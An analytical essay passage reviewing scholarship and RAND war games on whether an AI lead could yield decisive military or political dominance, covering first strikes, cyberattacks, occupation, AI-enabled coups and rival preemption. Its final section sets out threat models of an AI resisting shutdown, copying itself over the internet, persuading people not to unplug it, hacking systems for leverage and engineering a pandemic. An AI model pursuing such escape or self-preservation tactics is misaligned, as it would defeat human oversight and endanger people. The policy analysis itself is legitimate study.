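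The first strike would also have to be almost perfect. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers has only about a 37% chance of destroying them all. Fearon adds that nobody could test the whole operation in advance, so the attacker could not get the real odds even from a very capable AI.

However, nuclear forces may be easier to find than most analysts suppose. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* argues that American intelligence had important and under-appreciated success in tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War. Pimpale writes that in the 1980s the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines. But the United States did not attack, and tracking submarines is only one of the four tasks.

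Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare such a strike after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. America currently leads China by months. His scenario assumes AI that can do most office work and programming but isn't superintelligent, so a faster explosion might shorten the preparation. The attacker would still have to build and launch the satellites and interceptors, and rivals can watch launches. He suggests that an attacker might disguise orbital weapons as a data centre in space. But a secret weapon can't frighten anyone into surrender, so the attacker would have to use it, and one spy could ruin the plan. Announcing the weapon might bring victory without a war, but it would give the rival time to respond.

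Pimpale expects the side with better AI to improve its weapons faster than the defender can adapt. If the lead is a matter of months, Fearon's argument is stronger, because hiding a bomb in a harbour takes no advanced technology, while building a missile shield takes years. A lead of several years would be more worrying, especially if the defender failed to react.

Some measures that would preserve a defender's deterrent would also make an accidental war more likely. Goldstein and Salib mention systems that launch nuclear weapons automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order, and a remote stockpile that a losing state could set off to cause a nuclear winter.

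Deterrence also protects only what a state would risk destruction to defend. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect a leader in AI to win proxy wars, so a United States that lost the race could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The rest rely on allies or their own armies, and some could be as outmatched by a leader with vastly better weapons as the countries that fought colonial wars without modern rifles. One power could therefore dominate much of the world without being able to rule Russia or China.

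### Cyberattacks

Hacking needs no new factories, so it is the fastest of the military routes. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of the American research organisation RAND warned a Senate committee of a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the victim unable to strike back in kind (The Washington Times, 2025). In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers.

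An attacker would have to break into many separate systems, stay hidden, disable them together and then exploit the confusion before the victim repaired them to gain control this way. Fearon accepts that a state able to do this while securing its own systems would gain a great deal, at least briefly. But the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or overthrow the victim's government. States already keep much of their nuclear equipment disconnected from outside networks and could isolate it further. Fearon also points out that if both sides suspect hidden intruders, neither can trust its own equipment, which might make both more cautious.

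The US Army has rehearsed a milder version in an exercise set during a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific, in which an enemy's AI launched repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, according to Breaking Defense. Executives from 14 technology companies took part, along with US Cyber Command. Because the organisers chose the premise, the exercise shows what the Army fears but is little evidence of who would win. Claude Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a lead in hacking that lasted only months, and an attacker with a similar lead would have to finish the later steps in that time.

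### Governing a defeated country

The coalition that decisively defeated Iraq's army in 1991 left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States also failed to get the political results it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, despite being far stronger than its opponents. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have violently resisted attempts at contact. The island is weak evidence because outsiders have little to gain there. Afghanistan and Iraq are better evidence because American forces overthrew both governments within about two months, then spent years failing to secure the replacements they wanted.

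Aschenbrenner argues that millions of robot police, with constant surveillance and very good lie detection, could control a population without loyal soldiers. A common rule of thumb for counterinsurgency is 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, occupying China would take about 28 million robots. A leader that started with one million would need almost five years if the number doubled every year, or almost five months if it doubled every month. Occupation by robots therefore depends on the industrial explosion as well as on better AI.

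A leader might not want to govern anyone, though. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* calls an advantage decisive if its holder could, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. To do this, a state might need to control only chips and data centres, and could leave taxes, schools and courts to local governments. It would have much less control than Bostrom's singleton, but could become one as its lead grew. The difficulty of occupation is a strong reason to doubt that a leader could rule other states directly, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could keep them from catching up.

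### Would rivals attack first?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, then China has a strong reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. They allow for exceptions if China doesn't understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or China expects to win the race itself. But they think a project of the required scale probably couldn't be kept secret, and if the race is close enough for China to hope to win, the United States may lose it.

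Such an attack could erase a six-month lead by delaying the project six months, without destroying it. According to Pimpale, *Superintelligence Strategy* (by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) accepts that a decisive advantage is possible in theory but argues that this possibility would push other countries to strike first.

There are good reasons to doubt that rivals would attack the leading state to stop an intelligence explosion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that nobody has experience of superintelligence and that politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed country over activity that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles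 in Cuba, and they think an attack would become more likely if a rival could see that an intelligence explosion was under way.

China may prefer to follow the United States closely. Karl Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House collection describes a strategy in which China lets the Americans work out how to build the technology, steals the results and tries to put them to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private laboratory. Following looks reasonable because China has stayed within months of the United States with far fewer chips.

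If rivals don't notice when the leader crosses the threshold, the leader avoids an attack during the software stage. But a missile shield would still take years of visible building, and 100,000 interceptors are much harder to overlook than a training run. Rivals may also react to a threshold that nobody has crossed. In another chapter of the collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when governments can only guess what others have, and that quick and fairly open progress would be safer. She acknowledges that this would require openness from the states with the most to gain from a secret lead.

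Whether governments could agree to hold back depends on how quickly a country that cheated could win. Katzke and Futerman think each side would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to, so inspections might be enough. Aschenbrenner thinks any such deal would be unstable, because a country that broke it could reach superintelligence before the others responded. Inspectors would have time to notice the long physical steps in Pimpale's analysis, which supports Katzke and Futerman's view, but a purely digital route to power would support Aschenbrenner's.

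The three risks in Rendall and colleagues' title are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all and point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls. They want the two countries to work together on safety research, which might succeed even if broader agreements fail. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller of RAND (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry hard to disable and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

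### Scenarios, war games and surveys

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight possible futures, three of which RAND summarises in a newsletter. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States grows stronger while others trail behind. In "Cold War 2", development is spread out and America's rivals gain, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction. The scenarios are illustrations, with no odds attached, but the contrast between the first two fits the evidence on copying, in that how far AI spreads affects who gains power from it.

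According to Girven, RAND's staff had run 52 two-hour sessions of nine crisis games by October 2025, with officials, researchers and people from industry. The sessions came to more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of players in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game called Two Moonshots, in which players advised the American president. In the first turn, they learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for direct government support.

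Players who believed that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up America's. Players who put safety first were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China. The game can't show whether the advantage is real, because it covered only American decisions and the players already held their beliefs about AGI. But it supports one part of Katzke and Futerman's argument, since belief in a decisive lead was enough to make people recommend risky policies.

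Survey evidence is mostly about speed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times as fast within five years of that point. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison requires a speedup in that range if the lead is one to three years. But the respondents were experts on AI, not war, and many forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they did.

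### A company under a government

Only rivals can stop a state that leads, but a company's own government can stop it by ordinary means, such as searching its offices, cutting the power to its data centres, arresting its directors or nationalising it. A company team that wanted to rule would therefore have to get past the local police well before it faced any country's nuclear submarines.

Early inventors were in much the same position. A court cancelled Arkwright's patents, and Watt depended on Parliament and the courts for his income. Neither had a machine that would have helped him resist. An AI company might have one, because the same system that writes its software could help it hack or outwit officials. Its government might also come to rely on it for defence, whereas the British government never relied on Arkwright in that way.

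The government also has to notice the company's lead in time. In Two Moonshots, the company announced its own breakthrough, but the players still wanted a better way to check such claims quickly. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take over AGI development to some extent, which would turn the company's lead into a state's. A company that wanted to keep control would have to hide its capabilities, win over its government or gain control of it.

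Hiding works only up to a point. Pimpale gives the example of a laboratory with a secret swarm of drones. The swarm is valuable only as long as the state doesn't know about it, and building it would take a factory, suppliers and months of production without a leak.

A company whose products millions of people already use would have to build very little to persuade them. AI also seems to be good at persuasion, judging by the title of a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues that Rendall and colleagues cite, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. But getting a general to disobey orders would be much harder than out-persuading an expert. Fearon accepts that little could stop an AI able to make large majorities believe anything, but he calls this ability fanciful and expects more distrust and division instead. Other companies and the government could also use persuasive AI to argue back.

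A company doesn't need a majority if it can win over the few officials who regulate it. Kokotajlo's corporation gained power mainly through lobbying. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a race with China for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. If so, companies already influence how their government sees the contest. But getting favourable policy is far from controlling a state, because an official can take a company's money and later turn against it, and voters can replace the official.

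States can also gain influence by offering benefits. Mateusz quotes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a coalition of democracies should share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that support its strategy. This could attract many allies, but a nuclear-armed rival that valued its independence could refuse.

The most direct route is a coup. Fearon cites *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI project might build an AI workforce loyal to one person, possibly with loyalties that are hard to detect. Ordinary coups fail when soldiers refuse to take part, and robot soldiers would not refuse. The seizure itself might take hours, but the armed forces would first have to hand much of their work to AI. That would probably take years, and any hidden loyalties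 would have to stay undiscovered throughout. Katzke and Futerman think a race makes this danger worse because it encourages speed and secrecy.

A coup looks like the most plausible way for a small group to gain great power, because the group would take over an army that others have built, much as Cortés and Pizarro tried to rule through captured emperors. A head of state is better placed to attempt a coup than a company director, since he already commands the army. But a successful coup in Washington would give the plotters control of only one country, and if they tried to rule the rest of the world, they would face the same nuclear-armed rivals as any other American government.

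### An AI acting for itself

An AI acting on its own would start with no army and no legal property, on computers that somebody else could switch off. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could overcome these limits by copying itself over the internet, persuading people not to unplug it, or breaking into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They also quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Its need for chips would limit these strategies, because a very large model runs only on powerful machines, most of which are in data centres whose owners can monitor them.

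Nuclear deterrence might work less well against an AI than against human leaders. A threat to destroy cities deters leaders who care about the people in them, and an AI might not care. But it would still need power stations and chip factories, and a nuclear war would destroy many of those, so it would have a strong reason to avoid one, at least until robots could keep its hardware running.

It could also use methods that a government would reject. A disease that kills 99% of humanity, Pimpale's example, would be no use to a democracy but might suit an attacker with no wish to spare anyone. Mateusz similarly argues that an AI might be able to take over or wreck civilisation even if it could not reliably win a war for one country by morally acceptable means. Fearon's doubts about conquest are therefore less reassuring in this case.

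In the 2023 survey, 40% of the researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such a system might not gain power, because people might stop it while it was still weak. Rendall and colleagues warn that this could produce its own race to strike first, in which people fear losing control of the AI and the AI expects them to shut it down. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that RAND has played out a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times, with players acting as the president's senior security advisers.

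Katzke and Futerman conclude that an AI able to defeat a rival superpower's armed forces would also be able to threaten the state that built it.
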